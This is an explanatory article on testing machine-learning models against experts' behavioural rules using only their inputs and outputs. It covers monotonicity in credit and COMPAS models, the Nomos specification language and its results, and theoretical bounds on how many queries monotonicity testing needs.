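# Testing AI models against experts' rules using only their inputs and outputs

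## What it means to test a model against a rule

A credit model takes facts about a loan applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and estimates how likely that person is to repay. A tester can check the model by scoring the same applicant twice, changing one fact in between, and comparing the two results with what a lending expert would expect. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 a year and the model returns 94, meaning an estimated 94% chance of repayment. (Lenders usually quote the probability of default, or PD, which is the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period. Here it is 6%.) When the tester raises the income to $45,000 and changes nothing else, the model returns 91.

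Most lenders would call that a fault. If the lender approves applicants at 92 and above, this applicant would lose the loan by earning more. The expert requires that a higher income never lower the score when all else stays equal. Such a requirement is a behavioural rule once someone has stated it precisely enough for a computer to check. The two versions of the applicant are a test pair, and a pair whose outputs break the rule is a violation.

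From the violation alone, the tester cannot tell which of the two scores is wrong. It does put a floor under the error, though. Write f(x) and f(x′) for the model's scores at the lower and the higher income, and t(x) and t(x′) for the true chances of repayment, which nobody knows. If the rule is right, then t(x) ≤ t(x′), and it follows that

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ |f(x) − t(x)| + |f(x′) − t(x′)|.

The left side is 3 points, so the two errors add up to at least 3 points, and at least one score is off by 1.5 or more. The tester can work this out from the two outputs and the rule, without a repayment record.

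### The model as a function, and how developers usually grade it

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, write a trained model as a function M: X₁ × … × Xₙ → Y. Each Xᵢ is the set of values that one feature, such as income or number of children, can take, and Y is the set of possible outputs. Black-box access means that the tester can choose inputs to this function and read its outputs, but cannot see the code, the training data or the weights (the internal numbers set by training). The same test therefore works on a neural network or a collection of decision trees. The tester can also invent inputs, such as an applicant who earns $45,000 and matches another applicant in every other respect, without having to find a real person who fits.

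Developers usually grade a model against recorded outcomes rather than rules. They collect past cases labeled with their true outcomes, train the model on some of them, and hold out the rest to measure its accuracy. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, did this with five public credit datasets. In one of them, Give Me Some Credit, the label is whether a borrower fell 90 or more days behind within two years. Koklev trained on 105,000 of these borrowers and tested on 45,000. For the online lender Lending Club, Koklev trained on loans issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, because a lender also has to score future applicants with a model built on past ones.

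Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is a poor measure when defaults are rare. Only 6.7% of borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset defaulted, so a model that predicts that nobody will default is right 93.3% of the time. Credit modellers therefore prefer the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

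### The oracle problem

Software testers call any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. A clerk with a calculator can serve as the oracle for a payroll program. One applicant's credit score has no such oracle, because the outcome is known only months or years later, and then only as default or no default. If a borrower with an estimated 6% probability of default (PD) defaults, that does not make the estimate wrong, since about six in every hundred such borrowers should default.

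The difficulty of testing a program without knowing the right answers is older than machine learning. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker described a class of programs that people write to find an answer, and would have no need to write if they already knew it. Xie, Ho and colleagues put many learning programs in that class in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (2010).

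But an expert who doesn't know whether 94 or 91 is correct can still say which of the two should be higher. Barr and colleagues call this kind of knowledge a partial oracle, meaning that it can be used to judge some behaviour but not all.

### From metamorphic testing to specification testing

Testers valued the tests that a program failed and set aside the ones it passed. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new tests from the passed ones, and chose the name because the new tests evolve from the old. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network nobody can check the answer by hand, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest route must be the same length in both directions. The tester can therefore swap the two ends, run the program again and compare the lengths. Chen and colleagues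 showed that this could expose an error in a program where one faulty line overwrote a known distance with a newly computed one without checking which was shorter.

Metamorphic testing is now the general name for testing by comparing outputs on related inputs when the correct output for each is unknown. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies that Chen co-wrote, divides it into four steps, which the loan example also follows. The tester picks a source input (the applicant), changes it according to the rule (a higher income), runs the system on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as the rule requires.

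Xie and colleagues applied the method to machine learning by planting random errors in the code of Weka, a widely used package of learning programs, and checking whether rules would expose them. One program they tested was k-nearest neighbours, which labels a new case by a vote among the k most similar training cases. It should measure similarity by adding up squared differences over all the attributes, but one faulty version used only the last attribute. On data with a strong signal, the correct program misclassified 0.06% of cases and the faulty one 1.55%, which is still low enough that few developers would suspect a bug. Reordering the attributes should not affect predictions, but it changed them in 7.67% of test pairs because the faulty version used only the last one. With a second method, naive Bayes, the rules exposed all five faulty versions that had the same error rate as the correct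 program, 0.07%.

Those experiments changed the training data and trained again, so what they tested was the learning program. The finished model is a different target. Training is over, the function is fixed, and the code that produced it may be free of bugs while the function still misbehaves. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, carried the programmer's idea of a bug over to this case: a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, the system's intended functionality. They proposed to check models against a list of specifications as well as against held-out data. The phrase "specification testing" stood in the post's original title, "Towards Robust and Verified AI: Specification Testing, Robust Training, and Formal Verification", which MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind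 asks what it means for AI to fail* preserves. In the sense used here, it means searching for inputs on which a model breaks a stated behavioural rule. (Econometricians use nearly the same words for something else, a check on whether a statistical model has the right form for its data.)

### Why an accurate model can break the rule

Held-out accuracy compares the model's output for each applicant with that applicant's label. It doesn't compare two versions of the same applicant, and it couldn't, because nobody made a loan to the version with the higher income, so that version has no label.

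Sharma and Wehrheim give an example small enough to check by eye. A bank has five past decisions on loans:

| Income ($ thousand) | Length of current contract | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| 17.8 | 5 | no |
| 25.0 | 2 | no |
| 25.5 | 15 | medium |
| 39.0 | 11 | medium |
| 100.0 | 20 | high |

In these data, a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan, but a decision tree can classify all five cases correctly and still break this pattern. For contracts shorter than 10, one such tree predicts no loan if income is below 30 and a high loan otherwise. For contracts of 10 or more, it predicts a medium loan if income is below 50 and a high loan otherwise. For an applicant with an income of 30, lengthening the contract from 9 to 10 therefore lowers the predicted loan from high to medium. None of the five applicants has both a contract shorter than 10 and an income of 30 or more, so no label constrained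 the tree's predictions there.

More data shrinks such gaps without closing all of them, and an average can hide those that remain. Kohli and colleagues describe software agents that matched average human performance at navigating three-dimensional mazes. Random sampling almost never found a maze on which the agents were likely to fail, but a deliberate search found some, several of them surprisingly simple. In *From Principles to Practice*, Hassan, Sardar and colleagues (2026) tested a model that identifies crops from satellite images against rules drawn from physics. The model's predictive performance did not prevent it from breaking the rules in 24.1% of the checks. Changes to the model and its training cut that figure to 3.8% while preserving over 97% of its original predictive performance.

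A model can also obey a rule and still predict badly. The model that predicts trouble for nobody obeys the income rule perfectly, because its output never changes. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, measured the same effect on 21 models that answer questions about a text with probabilities. The tests check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A reference model that ignores the text and spreads its probability evenly scored 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance. Rules that require the output to change help catch such models. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs edits that must not change the answer with edits that should change it, such as reversing a comparison in a problem. A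 model that repeats a memorised answer fails the second kind.

### Testing, verification and constrained training

Testing runs the model on chosen inputs and looks for violations of the rule. Formal verification proves, usually from the model's weights, that no violation exists in a stated range of inputs. Constrained training builds the rule into the training procedure, which can then produce only models that obey it.

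A single violation shows that a model breaks a rule, but passing every test is much weaker evidence that the model follows it, because the model might still break the rule on untested inputs. Kohli and colleagues write that "no amount of testing can formally guarantee" the intended behaviour.

Verification aims at that guarantee. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes its standard form, in which a verifier takes a mathematical model of the system, another of its environment, and a property, and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. Learned models fit this scheme badly because they are large and have little structure for a proof to use. The cleverhans blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) concluded, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test". Two years later,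 Kohli and colleagues described working methods for neural networks. One method passes a box of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and computes a box that contains every resulting output. If the worst point in the output box satisfies the property, the property holds for all the inputs. The bounds can be too loose, and the method then fails to prove a property that is true.

Credit modellers can use XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries, for constrained training. Both build a model out of many small decision trees, and Koklev explains that both can enforce a rule about direction by restricting how the trees split the data and what values their end points take. This requires control of the training, so a bank can do it with its own model. A supervisor examining the bank, or a customer who can only send applications to a vendor's system, has black-box access at best and can only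 test whether the model follows the rule.

### Whether the model obeys, and whether the rule is right

All three methods take the rule as given and test whether the model follows it. Querying the model, however many times, cannot show whether the rule is right.

Even rules that look safe can fail. Chen and colleagues warn that checking whether the route back is as long as the route out does not work for a network with one-way links. Xie and colleagues considered the rule that renaming the classes should change only the name in a prediction. Weka's k-nearest-neighbours program broke this rule without containing a bug. When two classes tied in the vote, the program chose whichever came first in the list, and renaming changed which class came first. Xie and colleagues therefore separate properties that a correct program must have, where a violation proves a defect, from properties that users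 merely expect, where it may not.

The income rule is an expectation that the mathematics of credit scoring doesn't guarantee, and it could be false for some lenders. If applicants state their own income and nobody checks, an unusually high figure may be exaggerated, so the fall from 94 to 91 might correctly reflect the risk. A flawed model can also pass the test if the rule is wrong in the same way. Koklev deliberately trained some models under constraints that pointed the wrong way, and such a model will pass every test of the rule it was built on.

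A rule can also be "right" in two senses. A lender may believe that higher earners default less, which repayment records can in principle confirm or refute. Or it may want the rule whatever the records show, because, as Sharma and Wehrheim point out, decisions are easier to justify when the model obeys it. The lender can then explain that an applicant received a larger loan because of a higher income. Repayment data cannot refute a rule adopted for that reason, but they can show how much accuracy the model loses by obeying it.

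## How an expert's requirement becomes a checkable rule

An underwriter, who decides on loan applications for a lender, might say that a higher income should never hurt an applicant. A computer can't check that sentence until someone specifies which applicants to compare and how the model's scores for them must relate. Two testers who specify these differently will test different rules, and the same model may pass one and fail the other.

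### Weak, strong and group monotonicity

A model is monotone in a feature if raising the feature never moves the output in the wrong direction. Sharma and Wehrheim give two definitions, which differ in what may happen to the other features. Let x and x′ be two applicants, with xᵢ and x′ᵢ their values of feature i. A model M is *weakly monotone* in feature i if, for every such pair,

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i together imply M(x) ≤ M(x′).

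Dropping the condition on the other features gives *strong monotonicity*:

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ implies M(x) ≤ M(x′).

The symbol ≤ stands for whatever order the values have. For instance, loan sizes are ordered no < low < medium < high. Ties satisfy both definitions, so "strong" does not mean that the output has to rise.

The loan tree from the previous section shows the difference. It is not weakly monotone in contract length, because at an income of 30 the predicted loan falls from high to medium when the contract lengthens from 9 to 10. It is weakly monotone in income, because a higher income never reduces the loan at any fixed contract length. But it is not strongly monotone in income, because an applicant with an income of 25 and a contract of 12 gets a medium loan, while one with an income of 28 and a contract of 5 gets nothing. Few lenders would object, since the higher earner has a much shorter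 contract.

Strong monotonicity is stricter than any lender would want. Take two applicants with the same income and different debts. Equal incomes satisfy ≤ in both directions, so the rule requires both M(x) ≤ M(x′) and M(x′) ≤ M(x), which means the outputs must be equal. The output of a model that is strongly monotone in income can therefore depend only on income. Sharma and Wehrheim note that "monotone" in the literature usually means the weak version, and they used that version to compare testing methods.

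Experts often have such expectations about several features at once. For a set F of features, M is *weakly group monotone* if

xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ for all j in F and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j outside F together imply M(x) ≤ M(x′).

For a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, Sharma and Wehrheim used earlier work and their own assumptions to choose age, weekly working hours, education and capital gains for F.

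A group rule lets one test pair raise several features together. In the loan tree, raising income from 30 to 45 and the contract from 9 to 10 lowers the loan from high to medium. To find the feature responsible, the tester raises them one at a time. An income of 45 with a contract of 9 still gets a high loan, so raising the contract causes the drop. The same reasoning shows that a model obeys the weak group rule exactly when it is weakly monotone in each feature of F, provided that every intermediate combination is a valid input.

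Sharma and Wehrheim also define a strong group version, in which the features outside F may change freely, and they consider it relevant in practice. But a model that satisfies this version can use only the features in F, by the same argument as for equal incomes.

### Rules that are not about direction

Some rules need only one input. If a lender refuses loans to people with no income, the tester sets the income to zero and reads the decision.

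Other rules require the output to stay the same, so they use an equals sign instead of ≤. Changing an offender's race should not change the predicted risk of another crime, and slightly changing an image's pixels should not change the label a classifier gives it. The tester must still be able to change the feature by itself, which the data don't always allow. German Credit, a widely used dataset of 1,000 loans from the 1970s, records sex and marital status in a single variable. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, single men share a code with women who are not single, so a tester can't use that variable to write a rule that changing sex alone must not affect the decision.

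Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, put all these rules into one family. A *k-safety property* is a rule that a tester can check by looking at k runs of the model together. In symbols, it has the form

for all x₁, …, xₖ: P(x₁, …, xₖ) implies Q(x₁, …, xₖ, M(x₁), …, M(xₖ)).

The precondition P picks out the inputs to compare, and the postcondition Q is what must be true of their outputs. The no-income rule has k = 1. Monotonicity and the rules about race and pixels have k = 2. A lender who expects each further $10,000 of income to matter less than the last would need k = 3, because comparing two gains requires scores at three incomes, such as $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000.

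The family also covers changes that no single feature captures. Under one of Christakis and colleagues' rules, a model that correctly reads a blurred image of a handwritten digit should also correctly read the sharp version. Blurring alters most of the pixels, so this isn't monotonicity in any single feature. Unlike most rules of this kind, it also requires the correct answer for each image. Another rule concerns a program that lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon. Lowering the ground gives the program more time and should never make it crash more often. Because the engines behave partly at random, the tester plays ten games with the ground at its original height and ten with it lowered, using the same random numbers for each pair of games. The tester then compares the number of safe landings.

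That makes it a 20-safety property (k = 20), but k depends on what counts as a run. Enişer (2025) points out in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* that k would be 2 if a single call returned the results of all ten games.

### One rule in Nomos, line by line

Christakis and colleagues designed Nomos (Greek for "law"), a language for writing such rules, and a program that tests models against them. One of their example rules is for models trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. It requires that more felonies never lower the predicted risk, and takes 13 lines to write in Nomos.

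Line 1 declares an input, `x1`, representing one offender's record. Line 2 reads the number of felonies in it, and line 3 adds a random whole number from 1 to 10. Line 4 creates `x2`, a copy of `x1` with the higher number of felonies. Line 5 is the precondition, `requires v2 <= 20`, which keeps the new number of felonies within a sensible limit.

Lines 6 and 7 name two outputs, `d1` and `d2`. Lines 8 to 11 hold ordinary Python code that calls the model once on each record and stores the results. Line 12 is a comment explaining that 0 means low risk, 1 medium and 2 high. Line 13 is the postcondition, `ensures d1 <= d2`. (MLCheck, another testing tool, marks the two conditions with the words "assume" and "assert".)

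Nomos translates these lines into a Python program that runs the tests. For the rules Christakis and colleagues wrote, the program is five to six times as long as the rule. It draws a record at random from a source the user has named, makes the change, checks the precondition, calls the model and checks the postcondition. If the precondition fails, the program draws again without counting the attempt as a test. The precondition therefore also affects the mix of cases tested. An offender with 15 felonies enters the tests only with an increase of 5 or less, and one with 20 is never a starting point.

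### What Nomos found

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 rules for models trained on six datasets. They trained a neural network and a decision tree for each of COMPAS and German Credit, and one model each for images, spoken commands, hotel reviews and moon landings. They ran 5,000 tests per rule, repeated this with 10 random seeds and averaged the results. Of the 30 rules, 24 were violated by at least one model. The version published in 2023 added two rules for a simulated walking robot, and both were violated, bringing the total to 26 out of 32.

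The German Credit rules are the closest to a lender's own rules. The table gives the average number of distinct violations in 5,000 tests. The instalment rate is the share of disposable income that goes to repaying the loan.

| Change to the application | Chance of credit must not | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger amount requested | rise | 0.0 | 122.3 |
| Smaller amount requested | fall | 0.0 | 75.4 |
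| Worse credit history | rise | 78.1 | 8.0 |
| Better credit history | fall | 122.8 | 31.2 |
| More years of employment | fall | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Fewer years of employment | rise | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| Higher instalment rate | rise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lower instalment rate | fall | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Promotion to a better job | fall | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| Demotion to a worse job | rise | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Both models were trained on the same loans but broke different rules. The tree often treated a larger request as a reason to lend, which the network never did. Only the network penalised promotions. Neither model was strong. The network was right in 78% of cases. The tree was right in 70%, about the same as approving everybody, since 700 of the 1,000 loans were good.

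Dividing these counts by 5,000, the number of tests, would understate how often the models broke the rules, because Nomos counted a repeated pair only once. Christakis and colleagues trained the models on 67% of the data and started the tests from the remaining 330 or so applicants, so each applicant came up about 15 times.

The rules in the table also come in pairs that express the same requirement in opposite directions. For example, worsening an applicant's credit history must not turn a refusal into an approval, and improving it must not turn an approval into a refusal. These two rules are equivalent over all possible inputs, but the network's violation counts for them are 78.1 and 122.8. The counts differ because Nomos takes one record from its source and generates the other, so it tests different pairs for each rule. For the moon lander, tests that lowered the ground found 124.5 violations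 on average, while tests that raised it found 3,334.5. A violation count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the inputs came from.

Christakis and colleagues also tried to improve the lander by starting some training games from positions where earlier versions of the program had broken a rule. In 8 of 10 training runs, the best version had fewer violations than its counterpart from normal training, and in the other two it had the same number. But in a later comparison by Enişer, the lander benefited only if the tester accepted a reward 3% below the best from normal training, and the walking robot did not benefit.

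### Passing a rule by ignoring the feature

No model violated the remaining six rules, but this is only weak evidence in the models' favour. For four of the six, Christakis and colleagues found that the feature the rule concerns almost never affected the output. Two of these four are the instalment-rate rules in the table, and the other two concern a COMPAS feature that marks someone as a repeat offender.

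A model that ignores a feature passes trivially, because ties count as passes. A model that ignores the instalment rate would also pass the opposite rule, that a higher rate must never *reduce* the chance of credit, even though no lender believes that rule.

The last two unviolated rules are that fewer felonies must not raise the predicted risk, and that removing the mark for a violent repeat offender must not raise it either. Christakis and colleagues suggest that the training data were enough to make these rules hold, but their counts for the mirrored rules are evidence against this. Adding felonies produced 42.9 distinct violations in the network and 3.5 in the tree, and adding the violent-offender mark produced 0.9 and 5.0. Each violation is a pair of records that, compared in the opposite direction, breaks one of the two rules the models seemed to obey. The tests missed these reversed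 violations because they started from real records, whereas the reversed violations start from invented ones.

The 22 rules for COMPAS and German Credit form 11 mirrored pairs, and each pair expresses one requirement. Nine of these requirements were each broken by at least one model. No model broke the other two, but they concern features that had almost no effect on the models' outputs.

A tester can detect trivial passes without extra queries by recording how often the output moved in the right direction, moved in the wrong direction or stayed the same. If it nearly always stayed the same, the test has shown only that the feature hardly affects the output.

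Ties are especially common when the tester sees a decision instead of a score. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) describes a version of Nomos that skips a call to the model when the answer cannot change the result of the test. Suppose the rule is that an approved applicant must stay approved when their salary rises from 50,000 to 55,000. If the model rejects the applicant at 50,000, the test passes without a second call. In 1,000 tests on German Credit, this version skipped the second call an average of 684 times.

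Testers can detect more from a model's scores than from its decisions. A fall in an applicant's score from 94 to 91 changes the decision only if the lender's cut-off lies between the two.

### From an underwriter's sentence to a rule

Suppose an underwriter says that someone who earns more should never do worse, other things being equal. A tester must make several choices before checking whether a model meets this requirement.

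A rule about direction must name the model's output. When income rises, a repayment score must not fall, whereas a probability of default (PD) must not rise. Income has a natural order, but many features consist of codes, and a mistake in their documentation can reverse a rule. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the popular 1994 release of the German Credit dataset contains several incorrect codings. The coding for foreign workers is reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appear to be German.

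Christakis and colleagues cite this release as the source of their data. Their rules about better or worse credit histories require the history codes to be ranked, but the corrected release lists that variable as categorical, with no order. If the documentation describes a good record as a bad one, a model may be behaving correctly when it is reported as violating a rule, so the network's 122.8 violations for improved histories should be treated with some caution.

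Whether a test finds a violation can depend on how much it changes the input. If a model returns 94 at an income of $40,000, 91 at $45,000 and 95 at $50,000, a test that always adds $10,000 to an income of $40,000 will miss the dip. A test that always adds $100 will find it only if it starts just below the point where the score drops. Choosing the size of the increase at random, as the felony rule does, avoids relying on a single size.

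A rule also has to suit the units of the data. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an unknown monotonic transformation has changed the loan amounts in German Credit. If the transformation preserves the order of the amounts, a tester can still require that a larger request never help the applicant. But a rule about requesting exactly 1,000 marks more would have no clear meaning.

**Permitted range.** The underwriter probably has ordinary salaries in mind, so the tester might limit the rule to incomes between $15,000 and $250,000 to exclude typing errors and people with unusual finances. These limits belong in the precondition, and the underwriter should see them, because a model can pass the test no matter how it behaves outside them.

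**Ties and tolerance.** A model built from decision trees returns the same score over whole stretches of income. A rule that demanded a higher score for every increase would flag nearly all of its test pairs, so the tester allows ties. Rounding or randomness in the model may also call for a small tolerance ε, which changes the postcondition to

M(x′) ≥ M(x) − ε.

Tolerances can add up. With ε = 0.5 and steps of $1,000, a score could fall by half a point at every step from $40,000 to $50,000 and lose 5 points in all without violating the rule. Testing large steps as well as small ones detects this kind of drop.

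### When everything else cannot stay equal

The phrase "other things being equal" is the hardest part to turn into a checkable rule, because some features depend on others. For example, lenders often give a model both an applicant's income and their debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments.

An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 towards debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. The tester raises the income to $5,000. If every other feature stays the same, including the ratio, the invented applicant must be paying $1,500 a month towards debts, so the test compares two people with different debts. If the debt payments stay at $1,200 instead, the ratio has to fall to 24%.

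The choice of what to hold fixed can decide the result. Suppose a model subtracts 2.4 points for this rise in income and adds half a point for each percentage point the ratio falls. If the tester holds the ratio fixed, the score drops by 2.4 points and the tester reports a violation. If the tester holds the debts fixed instead, the ratio falls by 6 percentage points, which adds 3 points, so the score rises by 0.6 and the model passes.

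For small changes, calculus gives the general relation. Write I for income, D for debt payments and r = D/I for the ratio. With D fixed, the score changes with income at the rate

dM/dI = ∂M/∂I − (r/I) · ∂M/∂r.

A test with a fixed ratio measures the first term on the right. A higher ratio normally lowers the score, so ∂M/∂r is negative and the second term adds to the total. A model can therefore fail with the ratio fixed and pass with the debts fixed. If a higher ratio never raises the score, a model that passes with the ratio fixed also passes with the debts fixed. Neither raising income nor lowering the ratio can then lower the score, so doing both together can't lower it either, as with the group rules above.

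German Credit contains a less obvious case. The data have no separate variable for income, but the instalment rate depends on income and on the size and length of the loan. If a tester doubles the amount and keeps the length and instalment rate the same, the applicant's disposable income must have roughly doubled too. A tester checking the rule that a larger request should never help is then comparing a borrower with a richer one, who might reasonably be more likely to get credit. If Christakis and colleagues changed only the amount, as their felony rule changes only the felonies, some of the tree's 122.3 violations may come from such comparisons. But the instalment rate is recorded in bands, so it could stay the same after a small increase in the amount even if income did not change.

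Some combinations are plainly impossible, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years at the same employer, and a precondition can exclude them. For a ratio, it is better to recalculate. Nomos allows users to add functions of their own, so the underwriter's sentence could become the following rule, with income in thousands of dollars and scores in tenths of a point:

```
input a;
var b := raiseIncome(a, randInt(1, 20));
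requires 15 <= getFeat(a, 1);
requires getFeat(b, 1) <= 250;
output before;
output after;
{
  before = score(a)
  after = score(b)
}
ensures before <= after + 5;
```

The added function, `raiseIncome`, increases the income, keeps the debt payments the same and recalculates the debt-to-income ratio. A version that kept the ratio the same would express a different belief, which is that if two people spend the same share of their income on debts, the higher earner should not do worse. An underwriter could reasonably hold either belief or both, so the tester has to ask which they hold.

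## What mathematics says about the number of tests needed

A program like Nomos can generate thousands of test pairs, so the tester has to decide how many are enough. That depends on what the tester wants to conclude and whether the tester can choose the model's inputs.

### What a clean run of random tests shows

Suppose a tester draws 5,000 random test pairs from a stated source and finds no violation. If the violation rate in that source is p and the draws are independent, each pair passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pairs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before a clean run becomes implausible, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

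(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 5,000 tests the result is 0.06%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound: if the violation rate were above 0.06%, more than 95% of such runs would have turned up at least one violation. (It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.06%. That would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.)

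Tests can easily miss rare violations. If one pair in 100,000 is a violation, 5,000 tests will find one with probability 1 − 0.99999^5000, or about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 tests.

The formula does not include the number of features, so 5,000 tests without a violation give the same 0.06% bound for a model with 10 inputs as for a model with 10,000. But the bound applies only to pairs drawn from the same source as those tested. In the German Credit experiments, for instance, a run without violations bounds the violation rate only for pairs built from the 330 or so applicants that Christakis and colleagues started from. A bound for future applicants must treat each applicant, rather than each pair, as an independent draw. If none of 330 randomly chosen applicants produces a violation, the bound on the share of similar applicants who would produce one under the same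 tests is 3/330, or about 0.9%.

Passing tests prove that a model obeys the rule only if they cover every possible input. Imagine a model with 100 yes/no features that refuses everyone except applicants with one particular unfavourable combination. A tester can discover the fault only by querying that combination, which is one of 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10^16 years. Researchers in property testing, the branch of computer science that studies such problems, therefore aim only to distinguish functions that obey the rule everywhere from functions that badly violate it. They accept either verdict on functions in between.

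### Distance from monotonicity

The standard setting is a function that takes d yes/no features and gives a yes/no output. For a lender, 1 is the favourable value of each feature, such as having a job or no missed payments, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. There are 2^d possible applicants. The function is monotone if giving an applicant more favourable features never turns an approval into a refusal. Monotonicity is the weak group rule from the previous section with every feature in the group.

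A function's *distance from monotonicity* is the smallest share of the 2^d inputs on which its output would have to change to make it monotone. The function is *ε-far from monotone* if this distance is at least ε.

This distance is different from the violation rate. For example, a model with two features, having a job and owning a home, might approve only applicants with neither. Refusing them too would make the model monotone, so the distance is one output in four, or 25%. Of the four pairs that differ in a single feature, two are violations, so the violation rate is 50%. If the tester also compares applicants who have neither with those who have both, three pairs in five are violations, and the rate is 60%.

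The violation rate can also be much lower than the distance. Suppose a model has 100 features but uses only one, missed payments, and uses it backwards, approving exactly those applicants who have missed payments. All possible applicants can be divided into pairs that differ only in this feature. Every pair is a violation and no two pairs share an applicant, so a repair must change at least one output in each pair, and the distance is 50%. But a tester who picks an applicant at random and changes one random feature will find a violation only if that feature is missed payments, so the violation rate for such pairs is 1%.

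The same pairing works for any function of this kind. A lemma in Minzer (2025), *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*, equates the number of outputs that need changing with the size of the largest set of violations in which no two share an input. One faulty approval can be part of hundreds of violations, all of which count towards the violation rate, but it adds at most one to the distance.

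### Changing one feature or many

The simplest procedure is the *edge tester*. The tester picks a random applicant, changes one random feature and compares the two outputs. If the possible applicants are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, each such pair is an edge. Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Testing Monotonicity* (2000) that O(d/ε) queries (at most a constant times d/ε) are enough to reject, with high probability, a function that is ε-far from monotone. The edge tester never rejects a monotone function, because it rejects only when it finds a violation.

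Their proof repairs the function by sorting its outputs. Start with one feature and, wherever a pair that differs only in that feature is a violation, swap the two outputs. Then do the same for the next feature. Sorting along one feature never increases the number of violations along another, so after d rounds the function is monotone, and the repair has changed at most two outputs for each violating edge in the original. If there were V violating edges, then ε · 2^d ≤ 2V. The cube has d · 2^(d−1) edges in total, and so

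share of edges that are violations = V / (d · 2^(d−1)) ≥ ε/d.

This inequality turns a bound on the violation rate into a bound on the distance. After n clean edge tests, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 3/n, so the bound on the distance is 3d/n. For a model with 100 yes/no features (d = 100), the bound on the distance after 5,000 clean tests is 6%.

Khot, Minzer and Safra (2015), in *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems*, made the number of tests grow more slowly with d by changing many features in one pair. This can help to catch the backwards model, for example. A random applicant has about 50 unfavourable features. If the tester makes 10 of them favourable at once, the chance that missed payments is among those 10 is about 10%, compared with 1% if the tester changes only one.

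Changing too many features can hide a fault, because the other changes may also affect the decision. Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2023), in *A d^(1/2+o(1)) Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions*, explain why changing about √d features works well. For most applicants, that many random changes will probably not alter the decision. So if an applicant's decision is wrong with respect to one feature, the tester has a chance of about √d/d, or 1/√d, of including that feature, and the other changes will probably not hide the violation.

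Khot and colleagues showed that a suitable test of this kind rejects an ε-far function with probability at least about ε²/√d, so roughly √d/ε² queries are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. This improves on the d/ε queries for changing one feature at a time only when ε is larger than 1/√d. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, both formulas give 1,000. With 10,000 features and the same ε, changing many features at once needs 10,000 queries, while changing one at a time needs 100,000. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, changing many needs 10 million queries and changing one needs 100,000. A lender whose model has 100 features and who cares about small faults gets the better guarantee from single changes, which also identify the feature responsible.

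### Whether it helps to adapt the tests

Both procedures fix their queries in advance. In November 2025, Chen, Chen and colleagues proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* that choosing each query in light of the earlier answers does little to reduce the number needed for functions in general. For any constant c > 0, there is a distance at which every tester needs at least about d^(1/2−c) queries, even one who adapts and may give the wrong verdict a third of the time.

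The proof constructs functions on which any tester struggles:

1. There are two random recipes for making functions. The monotone recipe always produces a monotone function, while the faulty recipe has a good chance of producing one that is far from monotone. A reliable tester must be able to tell which recipe produced a function.
2. Both recipes divide the typical applicants, who have about half their features favourable, into an enormous number of small regions. A region's conditions each name about √d random features. Some conditions require all the named features to be favourable, and others require them all to be unfavourable.
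3. The monotone recipe flips a coin for each region and gives everyone in it the same answer. The faulty recipe picks one secret feature for the whole function. In each region, a coin flip decides whether to approve the applicants who have the secret feature or those who lack it.
4. To see a difference, the tester must query two applicants in the same region who differ in the secret feature.
5. Changing many features at once would reach the secret feature sooner, but changing many more than √d of them almost certainly breaks one of the region's conditions. Each query can therefore check only about √d of the d candidates, and checking them all takes about √d queries.

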